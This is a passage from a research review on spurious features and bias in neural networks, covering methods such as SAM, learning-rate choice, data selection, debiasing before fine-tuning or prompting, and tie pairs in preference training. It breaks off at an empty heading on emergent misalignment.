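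Nguyen and colleagues also tried USEFUL on Waterbirds, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. USEFUL improved results on the balanced test set by 5.8%, about as much as SAM (6.2%). The paper does not report in-distribution or worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, so the evidence that USEFUL improves accuracy and the evidence that it improves robustness come from different datasets.

### Why sharpness-aware minimisation learns features more evenly

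Standard gradient descent measures the slope of the loss at the current weights and steps downhill. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first takes a small step uphill, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. It is designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Nguyen and colleagues explain its effect on simplicity bias using a small convolutional network and two useful features, one of which is stronger and so learned faster. The gradient for a feature's weight is proportional to the cube of the feature's strength times the square of the weight. Suppose the fast feature has strength 1, the slow one has strength 0.5, and both weights start at 0.10.

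- With standard gradient descent, the pushes are in the ratio 0.0100 to 0.00125, so the fast feature grows 8 times as quickly. Its lead then widens, because a larger weight attracts a larger push.
- With SAM and an uphill step of length 0.05, most of the step comes off the fast feature, because the slope is steepest there. The weights become about 0.050 and 0.094. The pushes measured at that point are about 0.0025 and 0.0011, so the fast feature grows only 2.3 times as quickly.

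In early training, the gap between the two weights is provably always smaller with SAM than with standard gradient descent, though SAM still learns the fast feature first. In a simulation, learning of the fast feature sped up sharply around step 250 with standard gradient descent and around step 450 with SAM. By the end, SAM had learned more of the slow feature than gradient descent had.

The same theory motivates USEFUL. Strengthening the slow feature by the right amount makes a standard gradient step balance the features as a SAM step does. USEFUL approximates this by duplicating the examples learned late.

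### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at many learning rates, in most cases until the networks classified every training image correctly. Higher rates generally gave higher unbiased accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies across the rates they tried.

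| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Dim digit | Bright digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of corruption | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| MNIST–CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST–CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |

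The learning rate made almost no difference to the fully connected network in the last row. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Last-layer retraining reached 88.3% on that dataset with a different network, so a well-chosen learning rate does not replace group labels.

Barsbey and colleagues argue that while the network follows the spurious feature, large steps make its output scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the exceptions it gets wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the exceptions are 2.5% of the images, and the predicted class scores 1 higher than the other. The loss is 0.31 on each correct image and 1.31 on each exception, so the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total. If the scores grow fivefold, these losses become 0.007 and 5.007, and the exceptions contribute 95%. Reducing the loss now depends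 mainly on the exceptions, much as it would if someone had reweighted the data.

Unbiased accuracy was highest in the runs where the exceptions' share of the loss peaked highest. This is a correlation across runs with different learning rates, and the learning rate also changes other things about training.

To check whether the learning rate is special, they varied other settings one at a time. These are the best unbiased accuracies for ResNet-18.

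| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST–CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| Penalty on squared weights, with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

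Judged on accuracy alone, changing several other settings works nearly as well as changing the learning rate. Momentum and batch size also affect the size or noisiness of each step, so they may work similarly. Adaptive SAM did much worse on MNIST–CIFAR, so a method that in theory learns features more evenly may not be enough when the core feature is hard to learn.

The networks trained at high learning rates were also more compressible, as they kept more of their unbiased accuracy after the researchers removed many of their filters. Barsbey and colleagues' main claim for a high learning rate is that it improves both robustness and compressibility more consistently than the other settings do.

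They did not report in-distribution accuracy on the biased datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, higher rates raised test accuracy, and maps of which pixels influenced the predictions showed less influence from the background. They infer that part of the accuracy gain comes from avoiding hidden shortcuts, though the maps alone can't establish that.

Nguyen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate above 0.1 increased error on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with Barsbey and colleagues' results because many of their comparisons start at a rate of 0.001. The rates they call "large" are therefore often ordinary, and the small rates hurt performance.

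### Suppressing easy features and selecting examples

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, intervene in the layers near the input. They assume that these layers learn simple features quickly and pass them on, which leaves little training pressure on later layers to learn more complex ones. Their feature sieve discourages the early layers from producing features that already predict the label, so later layers have to learn others.

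Sometimes the simplest feature is the core one, and erasing it would make the classifier worse. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore use the error on new data to decide how strongly to apply the sieve. They report that their classifiers are more accurate overall than standard baselines. But if the new data contain the same shortcut, the method may keep it because relying on it lowers the error.

Fazla and Hashemi change the training set instead. They first train a biased network, giving more weight after each pass to the examples that are easiest for it. They then train a second network by combining its predictions with the first network's, as in product of experts, so that it learns mainly what the first one missed. An example's average loss in the first network measures how hard its spurious feature is to learn, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its core feature is to learn.

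The method uses these scores to choose 10% of the data to keep. It takes the examples that were hard for the biased network, which are mostly the exceptions, and fills any remaining places with examples covering a range of core difficulty. A new network then gets standard training on this subset. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Training set | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
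|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, classes balanced | 81.2% / 98.0% | 56.6% / 76.0% | 73.2% / 87.3% | 66.0% / 83.3% |
| All images, groups balanced | 90.0% / 98.2% | 81.5% / 91.8% | 75.7% / 88.5% | 74.5% / 87.2% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% / 96.7% | 1.8% / 24.8% | 66.0% / 81.8% | 51.1% / 76.1% |
| Selected 10% | 91.9% / 92.8% | 83.4% / 91.8% | 79.4% / 85.0% | 84.3% / 86.9% |

Compared with the first row, the selected images raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets and average accuracy on two. But the average on Colored MNIST cannot be in-distribution accuracy. Colour matches the label in 99.5% of the training images, so a network that relied on colour would score about 99.5% in distribution, yet standard training scored 76.0%. Colour must be much less closely linked to the label in the test data, so a more robust network should score higher there.

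On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Balancing the groups while keeping all the images gave 98.2% average accuracy and 90.0% worst-group accuracy. Someone with group labels could therefore have avoided the entire drop in average accuracy by accepting worst-group accuracy 1.9 points lower.

### Robustness to corruption that fades during training

In August 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues reported in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that standard training can make a network's first layers more sensitive to image damage. They compared these layers' responses to clean images and to the same images with noise, blur or other damage. The responses were most similar early in training and became less similar later. Deeper layers did not show this decline in similarity.

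Two methods are designed to preserve the first layers as they were early in training. Early-phase stabilisation freezes these layers after a few passes over the data and keeps training the rest. Asymmetric weight reversion trains all the layers, later resets the first layers to a saved early version, and then updates them only very slowly.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with the first method and to 43.1% with the second. SAM reached 39.8%. The next table shows results for the two methods combined with other training recipes. Each cell gives ordinary ImageNet accuracy, then average corruption error (lower is better).

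| Training recipe | Without either method | Early-phase stabilisation | Weight reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1% / 73.4 | 76.2% / 72.9 | 74.1% / 72.4 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% / 74.9 | 74.3% / 74.1 | 74.3% / 73.0 |
| CutMix | 76.9% / 77.1 | 74.3% / 75.7 | 74.4% / 76.0 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6% / 76.5 | 74.5% / 75.4 | 74.7% / 75.2 |
| Dropout | 76.3% / 77.6 | 73.9% / 75.7 | 74.0% / 76.6 |

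Corruption error fell in all ten cases, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points in nine of them. The exception was AugMix with early-phase stabilisation, where both measures improved slightly.

Results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet were more favourable. Accuracy on clean images rose in three of ten combinations and fell by at most one point in the others. With EfficientFormer, a small transformer, early-phase stabilisation raised this accuracy from 91.6% to 92.5% and lowered corruption error from 71.4 to 66.7. Both measures can therefore improve, but the full ImageNet results suggest that later training of the first layers usually improves accuracy on clean images.

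Noise and blur are not spurious features, so these results don't show that the frozen networks rely less on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues limit their claim mainly to low-level damage to images.

### Irrelevant inputs during training and at inference

A network can also learn the wrong thing from inputs that have no real link to the label. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026), Zhang and Liu tested whether such inputs cause harm during training or when the trained network makes predictions.

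The experiment used networks with one hidden layer, trained on synthetic examples each with 3,124 inputs, of which only 80 carried information about the label. Half of the examples belonged to a hard group, whose labels depended on a combination of four factors. The table gives accuracy on that group for three common training algorithms. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Irrelevant inputs during training | Irrelevant inputs at test time | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
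|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Present | Removed | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Present, but their first-layer weights frozen | Present | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Removed | Present | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Removed | Removed | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

Removing the irrelevant inputs after training did nothing, but freezing their weights at the random starting values helped a lot, even though the inputs still reached the network. So most of the damage came from the network adapting to those inputs during training. With 8,192 training examples and thousands of irrelevant inputs, many inputs match some of the labels by chance, and a network can use these coincidences to memorise examples.

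The training and test data had the same distribution in this task, so the recovery also raised in-distribution accuracy. A 20-point rise on half the examples adds 10 points overall if accuracy on the other half stays the same.

Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, which might itself have reduced memorising. But freezing only the weights on the 2,724 background inputs removed 87% of the trainable weights and left accuracy on the hard group near 50%, which is evidence that the smaller number of weights isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and Liu suggest a comparison with equal numbers of trainable weights.

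The benefit did not extend to every task. In a mixed task with weaker signals, spurious features and a rarer hard group, keeping only the useful inputs raised overall accuracy by 2 to 4 points but left accuracy on the hard group between 50.7% and 52.4%.

Another task did require trading accuracy for robustness. The label was the majority of 17 weak signals, and one strong spurious feature matched it in about 90% of training examples. With SGD, accuracy was 98.2% when the spurious feature matched the label and 35.7% when it did not. Removing the feature during training raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 67.2% to 80.4%. But the original network would score about 92% on data with the training proportions (0.9 × 98.2 + 0.1 × 35.7), so removing the feature lowers in-distribution accuracy by roughly 11 points. Correcting the network from the first step did not avoid this loss.

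### Has anyone tested timing itself?

A good test of timing would apply the same correction at different points in training, keep the total amount of training equal, and measure both in-distribution accuracy and robustness. None of these experiments does all of that for a spurious feature.

Most of these studies compare an early method with a different late one. For example, training on Fazla and Hashemi's selected subset gave worst-group accuracy 4 to 9 points higher than last-layer retraining on Colored MNIST, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. On Waterbirds, the two methods had almost equal worst-group accuracy (91.9% and 92.1%), but last-layer retraining had higher average accuracy (96.7% against 92.8%). The methods also differ in their data and use of group labels, so these results can't show which difference mattered.

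Nguyen and colleagues varied the point at which USEFUL divides the examples into clusters, and found that dividing them too early or too late worked less well. But USEFUL always restarts training afterwards, so the duplicated examples are present from the first step in every version. The experiment therefore shows when the network's outputs are most informative, but not whether adding the duplicates halfway through training would work equally well.

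Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001 by a chosen step. When that step was 1,000, about two passes over the data, they got almost the full benefit of keeping the rate high throughout. They did not test a low rate followed by a high one, which would show whether the early period at a high rate is necessary as well as sufficient.

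Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test, though they measured robustness to corruption rather than to spurious features. They froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different times, from the start of training to the fortieth pass over the data. Every version was more robust than a network trained the standard way, and freezing earlier gave slightly more robustness. They did not report how the timing affected ordinary accuracy.

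This test also raises a problem for their explanation. Freezing at the very start leaves the first layers with random weights, yet it worked about as well as freezing later, or better. The benefit may therefore come more from limiting how much these layers adapt to clean images than from anything useful they learn early on.

Weight reversion was more sensitive to timing. Robustness was highest when the researchers restored the early weights at pass 20, and it dropped when they waited beyond pass 35. A later reversion also leaves the deeper layers less time to adjust to the restored ones, so extra training afterwards might recover the lost robustness.

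Zhang and Liu compared a correction throughout training with one at inference, so their comparison does not show whether a correction halfway through training would have been too late. Their test-time removal is also weaker than last-layer retraining because it refits no weights. They note that a new last layer might still recover the useful information.

As a better experiment, they propose saving a partly trained network, copying it, and restricting the updates in some of the copies while keeping the data and computing time equal. They would make the copies at several points in training and, for comparison, retrain the last layer of an uncorrected copy. This would show whether an early correction does anything that a late one cannot.

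## Does debiasing a pretrained model carry over to later tasks?

Many people build a classifier by fine-tuning a model someone else pretrained. If that model's biases reappear in every later task, correcting them once, before anyone chooses a task, would help all the tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pretrained model's biases affect later tasks. In its strong form, biased associations from pretraining carry over into later tasks and do harm there. In a weaker form, the pretrained model mostly determines how much harm occurs.

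Much of the research concerns social biases in language models, such as associating surgeons with men. These studies usually measure bias as a gap in error rates between groups, which is related to worst-group accuracy but not the same.

### How a bias can survive fine-tuning

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic mechanism with a linear classifier. Each step of gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value in the training example, so if the value is always zero, the weight never changes. Suppose pretraining gave a weight of 1 to the shape of a bird and 3 to a yellow square in the corner, and no image in the new task has a square. Fine-tuning may change the weight for the shape, but the weight for the square stays at 3, so a square in a later image could easily change the prediction.

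If squares appear at random in the new images, relying on them causes errors, so fine-tuning shrinks the weight on them. If squares match the new labels, fine-tuning can increase the weight again, even from zero. Debiasing the pretrained model should therefore matter most when the new data contain no squares, and least when squares match the labels.

To test whether a bias from pretraining carries over to later tasks, Salman and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet after adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs, then adapted it to other image datasets that had no squares. Adding a square to test images that a network had classified correctly caused errors more often in this network than in one with ordinary pretraining. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network. When they put squares on random images in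 the new training data, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but retraining the last layer did not fully remove it.

A bias involving gender was harder to remove. The researchers pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA photographs, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other photographs, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the network still relied on gender more than a network pretrained on balanced data did.

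Ordinary ImageNet pretraining also leaves biases of this kind. A chain-link pattern laid over a photograph makes a network trained on ImageNet more likely to predict "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has no fence class, but after the network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the pattern still pushed its predictions towards one class. The pattern had no such effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

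### Debiasing on one task before training on another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a correction can carry over as well. Their method, upstream bias mitigation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one task while debiasing it.
2. Discard the classifier layer and attach a new one.
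3. Fine-tune the whole model on another task, without any further debiasing.

The model was debiased with two methods. One adds a penalty if removing a listed word, such as "Muslim", changes the prediction. The other trains a second classifier to predict a sensitive attribute, such as dialect or gender, from the model's features, while training the model to make that classifier fail.

The first number in each table cell is performance on the later task, measured by accuracy for toxicity and by F1, which combines precision and recall, for the others. The second is bias, where lower is better. For hate speech, bias is the sum of the differences between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. For toxicity, it is the false-positive rate on tweets in African American English. For coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, it is the gap in F1 between sentences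 that fit gender stereotypes and those that contradict them.

| Later task (earlier task) | No earlier task | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, debiased | Debiased on the later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab (hate speech on Stormfront) | 49.6 / 20.0 | 47.8 / 14.0 | 49.9 / 12.2 | 43.4 / 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront (hate speech on Gab) | 53.7 / 11.5 | 55.8 / 8.3 | 56.4 / 6.9 | 51.5 / 3.8 |
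| Toxicity (another toxicity dataset) | 91.5 / 21.2 | 91.3 / 21.0 | 91.2 / 18.8 | 91.1 / 22.5 |
| Coreference (occupation) | 76.5 / 8.0 | 76.7 / 10.5 | 76.3 / 9.3 | – |

Training on a related task can change bias by itself, so the fair comparison is between the two middle columns of results. On Gab, bias fell from 20.0 to 14.0 without debiasing. Debiasing lowered it further to 12.2, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The toxicity result is more convincing because bias fell from 21.0 to 18.8 with little variation. In coreference, training first on occupations made the model more biased, and debiasing undid about half of the increase.

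Debiasing beforehand also lowered performance by at most 0.3 points in any row. Debiasing directly on the hate-speech tasks reduced bias much more, but F1 fell by 6.2 points on Gab and 2.2 on Stormfront.

Jin and colleagues also looked into why the correction lasts. Debiasing had reduced the influence of group names on the predictions and made that influence less sensitive to changes in the model's weights. The influence stayed low throughout the later fine-tuning.

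A correction meant to serve many tasks should be able to cover several biases at once. Jin and colleagues trained a single model on both Gab and a toxicity dataset, debiasing it for both. Compared with the same training without debiasing, bias on Stormfront fell from 11.0 to 8.4, but F1 fell from 56.8 to 53.9, and bias on the later toxicity task barely changed. When they used Stormfront in place of Gab, one version of the method left bias on Gab unchanged and another raised it from 12.4 to 21.3. When they added a third dataset, one version failed to produce a usable coreference model in five of six runs.

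### When debiasing beforehand does little

Steed and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, on two tasks. The first was identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, where they measured bias as the ratio of the model's success rates on biographies with "she" and with "he". The second was labeling Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless, where they measured how often the model wrongly flagged comments that mention a term such as "gay".

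Before fine-tuning, they used fill-in sentences such as "she is a surgeon" to measure RoBERTa's existing associations. They then tried to change those associations by adding random noise to the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) or by replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning and how closely the final biases, across occupations or identity terms, correlated with those of a model that started from ordinary RoBERTa.

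| Starting point | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: correlation | Comments: accuracy | Comments: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 86.3% | – | 94.3% | – |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |

On the biographies, a model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias as RoBERTa, so the fine-tuning data must have been enough to produce it. On the comments, noise and the lack of pretraining both reduced the median bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink, and accuracy fell by as much as 27 points.

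They also tried a method meant for debiasing, which finds the directions in the embeddings that encode gender and subtracts them. It reduced bias in the fill-in sentences, but after fine-tuning the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". Applying the method at 50 times its normal strength left the pattern of final biases almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96.

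A regression then compared how well bias in the pretrained model and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the final bias. For ordinary RoBERTa on the biographies, the pretrained model's bias explained only 3% of the variation. Adding the share of "she" biographies in each occupation raised this to 50%. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of success rates. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as debiasing had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio, opposite to the hypothesized direction.

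Pretraining mattered more for the comments. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with a term came with a 3.7% rise in false positives, while a 10-point increase in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic came with a 6.3% rise. So the weak form of the hypothesis fails on both tasks, but the pretrained bias still has some effect on the comment task.

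Even if the fine-tuning data explain most of the bias, balancing those data by gender may do little to remove it. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with "she" and "he", but the final biases still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Balancing the numbers does not change how the biographies describe men and women, and a model can pick up on differences in those descriptions.

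Deleting identity terms from every comment also failed, at least with pretraining. The final biases correlated with the original ones at 0.93 for RoBERTa, but only at 0.09 for a model without pretraining. This is similar to the yellow square that never appears in the new data, because fine-tuning without the word "gay" gives the model no examples that would correct what it already associates with the word. So pretrained bias did carry over in this experiment, even though debiasing the pretrained model had done little in the others.

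### Models adapted by prompting

People often adapt a language model by writing instructions or examples into its input, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's biases carry over when it is adapted this way. The task, given to the openly available models Llama 3 (in two sizes), Falcon and Mistral, was to decide which of two occupations a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it for "he" than for "she". They did this before prompting, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, and after prompting, by asking multiple-choice questions.

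Across occupations, the biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. In a question-answering task that covered other attributes, the lowest correlation for each attribute ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) found that the gender correlation stayed at 0.92 or more even when the prompts told the models to be fair or biased.

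But a correlation shows only whether the same occupations are biased in the same direction. If prompting halved every bias, the correlation would still be 1. Interpreting the results for the smaller Llama model therefore requires all three columns below. Half of the sentences used to measure accuracy contradict a stereotype, so a model cannot score well by following stereotypes.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
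|---|---|---|---|
| Before prompting | 80.6% | 36.9 | – |
| Plain prompt | 94.9% | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Prompt asking for gender equality | 94.2% | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| 100 examples that contradict stereotypes | 90.5% | 20.6 | 0.92 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 90.3% | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Prompt stating that "most" workers fit the opposite stereotype | 96.0% | 9.3 | −0.47 |

A plain prompt lowered bias by about a quarter but left its pattern almost unchanged. The last prompt raised accuracy and reduced bias, but its writer must know the stereotypes in advance. Results also varied by model. The placeholder method left the correlation at 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon.

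Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the most direct solution is to build fairer pretrained models. That is plausible when the weights stay the same, but their evidence is indirect because they did not debias a pretrained model and then prompt it.

### What decides whether a bias carries over

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the later stage changes the model. Prompting changes no weights, and retraining the last layer changes few, so both leave most of what the model learned in place. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, falls in between. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned with the smallest additions may retain the original model's bias. But *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), which covers both image and language models, found that LoRA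 was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning and that the size of the additions had little effect on fairness.

Freezing a debiased model's weights does not reliably preserve the correction, either. When Jin and colleagues froze their debiased model and trained only a new classifier, bias on Gab fell further, from 12.2 to 7.8, but F1 dropped by 4.5 points. On the toxicity task, the false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 18.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 83.3%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the new task and so relies on simple spurious features.

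Changing a model's weights also doesn't always remove a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, a general fine-tuning stage that teaches models to follow requests. The biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.98 or more, although their average size fell slightly.

The contents of the fine-tuning data seem to matter more than bias in the pretrained model. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one image network to classify gender and others to classify attributes such as hats. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA photographs for 11 new attributes. The gender network was more biased than the others on only four of them. The difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning data, at about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

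Small changes to the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. Raising their share to 30% in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, cut the gap in false-positive rates between men and women from 0.46 to 0.27, while the network's ranking score (0.5 is chance) stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the score 0.85, so removing most of the bias only slightly reduced performance on data that still contained the correlation.

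Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since the gender bias in the age task survived fine-tuning of every layer. In that experiment, the earlier and later tasks were also the same, so the network may have started with a rule that already worked fairly well, leaving less for fine-tuning to correct. Rebalancing may have worked better here than on Steed and colleagues' biographies because a photograph of a face has fewer indirect clues that link gender to the label.

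*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) found that pretraining helps models handle unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. A pretrained model may need only a small dataset for the new task, so it may be feasible to debias that dataset by hand.

Differences in how researchers measure bias explain some of the remaining disagreement. Steed and colleagues compared results on fill-in sentences with error rates on a task, and the weak link they found may partly reflect the difference between those measures. Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure throughout, on the same weights, which makes a high correlation much more likely.

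### A newer test of debiasing beforehand

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, debiased three newer language models. They trained each model to give nearly equal probability to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" This shrank the gap between the answers by 85% to 93%. To measure the effect on other tasks, they then used the models to predict people's employment, income or credit risk from their records.

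After LoRA fine-tuning, the gap between men and women was smaller in 23 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy changed by less than one point on the employment and income data, but on the small credit dataset it fell by 3.6 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Phi. The gains in fairness were much smaller than the change in the models' answers. On employment and income, the gap in error rates (equalised odds) shrank by only 4% to 11%. Debiasing beforehand carried over, but most of the bias in these tasks must have come from somewhere else.

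Debiasing the pretrained model worked much better in one setting when combined with a change to the later task's data. Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language models, fitted a simple classifier to their features, and added a copy of each training record with the gender switched. Each table cell gives accuracy on the employment task, then the equalised-odds gap.

| Model | No debiasing | Model debiased beforehand | Gender-switched records added | Both |
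|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 74.7% / 0.268 | 75.1% / 0.258 | 76.3% / 0.262 | 76.6% / 0.167 |
| Gemma | 75.7% / 0.264 | 75.7% / 0.248 | 77.0% / 0.257 | 77.1% / 0.190 |
| Phi | 75.1% / 0.287 | 75.1% / 0.261 | 76.6% / 0.281 | 76.7% / 0.181 |

Either correction alone reduced the gap by less than 10%, but together they reduced it by 28% to 38%, and accuracy rose. This fits the linear example, in which an earlier correction lasts only if the new data do not reintroduce the bias. The benefit was much smaller when the models were fine-tuned. On the credit data, combining the corrections also lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points, almost entirely because of the added records.

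## Does one change in training fix several faults in language models?

In the employment experiments, debiasing a language model before fine-tuning helped most when the fine-tuning data changed too. Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on example answers or on people's choices between answers, so one change at this stage could affect many behaviours at once.

### Spurious features in preference data

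In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. If they tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices even when the extra words add nothing. Length is then a spurious feature, and the quality of the content is the core feature.

A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy made before training. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the model is than the copy to write it. The margin, *m*, is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's, and the loss is −ln σ(*m*), where σ is the logistic function. Training therefore widens the margin using any feature that predicts people's choices.

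*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature gains weight. If the preferred answers are longer on average, training rewards length directly. Length can also gain weight indirectly if it correlates with a core feature such as relevant detail. Collecting more comparisons from the same source removes neither effect.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features. A coin flip decides which answer to label as preferred, so the average loss on a tie is

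−½ × [ln σ(*m*) + ln σ(−*m*)]

The average loss is lowest when the margin is zero. A model that favours the longer answer by a margin of 2 has an average loss of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that favours neither. The core features are the same in both answers, so the model can reduce the loss only by relying less on the spurious features.

The table shows accuracy before and after adding ties. The first row comes from a simulation with a linear model, and the other two use Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

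| Task | Ties added | In-distribution accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated preferences | 500 | 86.0% → 84.2% | 71.0% → 81.1% |
| Choosing the better hotel | 2,000 | 97.8% → 97.9% | 73.4% → 95.8% |
| Choosing the safer answer, with emojis added | 2,000 | 96.1% → 92.6% | 71.1% → 84.0% |

In the simulation, unbiased accuracy rose and in-distribution accuracy fell because the model put less weight on the spurious features, which predict the preferred answer in distribution but not in the unbiased data. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 15.0 points to 3.1. The model still relied on those features somewhat, since the gap would be zero if it ignored them. Based on the simulation's settings, the best possible accuracy without the spurious features is about 83%, so any method that ignores them completely would lower in-distribution accuracy by about three points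 from 86.0%.

The hotel task had no such loss of accuracy, probably because price, distance and star rating nearly always determine which hotel is better. In the emoji task, the safer answer had more emojis in 97.5% of the training pairs, so a model could be right that often on those pairs just by counting emojis. Llama was much less accurate when it had to judge the text, and it lost accuracy when it stopped counting emojis.

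One set of ties corrected for seven spurious features in the hotel task, such as the building's age and the size of its lobby. But each tie changed all seven, so the result doesn't show that correcting for one feature would have reduced reliance on the others.

### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect on the weights if the model's margin *m* between the two answers is zero. Otherwise, the size of its effect is proportional to tanh(|*m*|/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has 7.6 times the effect of one with a margin of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative, which they can find just by running the trained model on each pair.

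In the simulation, training with 100 ties chosen this way raised unbiased accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for 100 random ties. It took about 300 random ties to reach the same level. On the hotel data, 500 chosen ties gave 92.9% and 500 random ties gave 85.7%. Choosing ties this way did not affect the results in the table above, because training there used every available tie.

Whoever builds the ties still has to know the spurious feature. A related method, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), treats factual content as the core feature and style as the spurious one. It labels every tie against the usual style preference and weights the ties so that the average difference in style is zero at the start of training, which cancels the direct effect but not the indirect one.

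### Emergent misalignment

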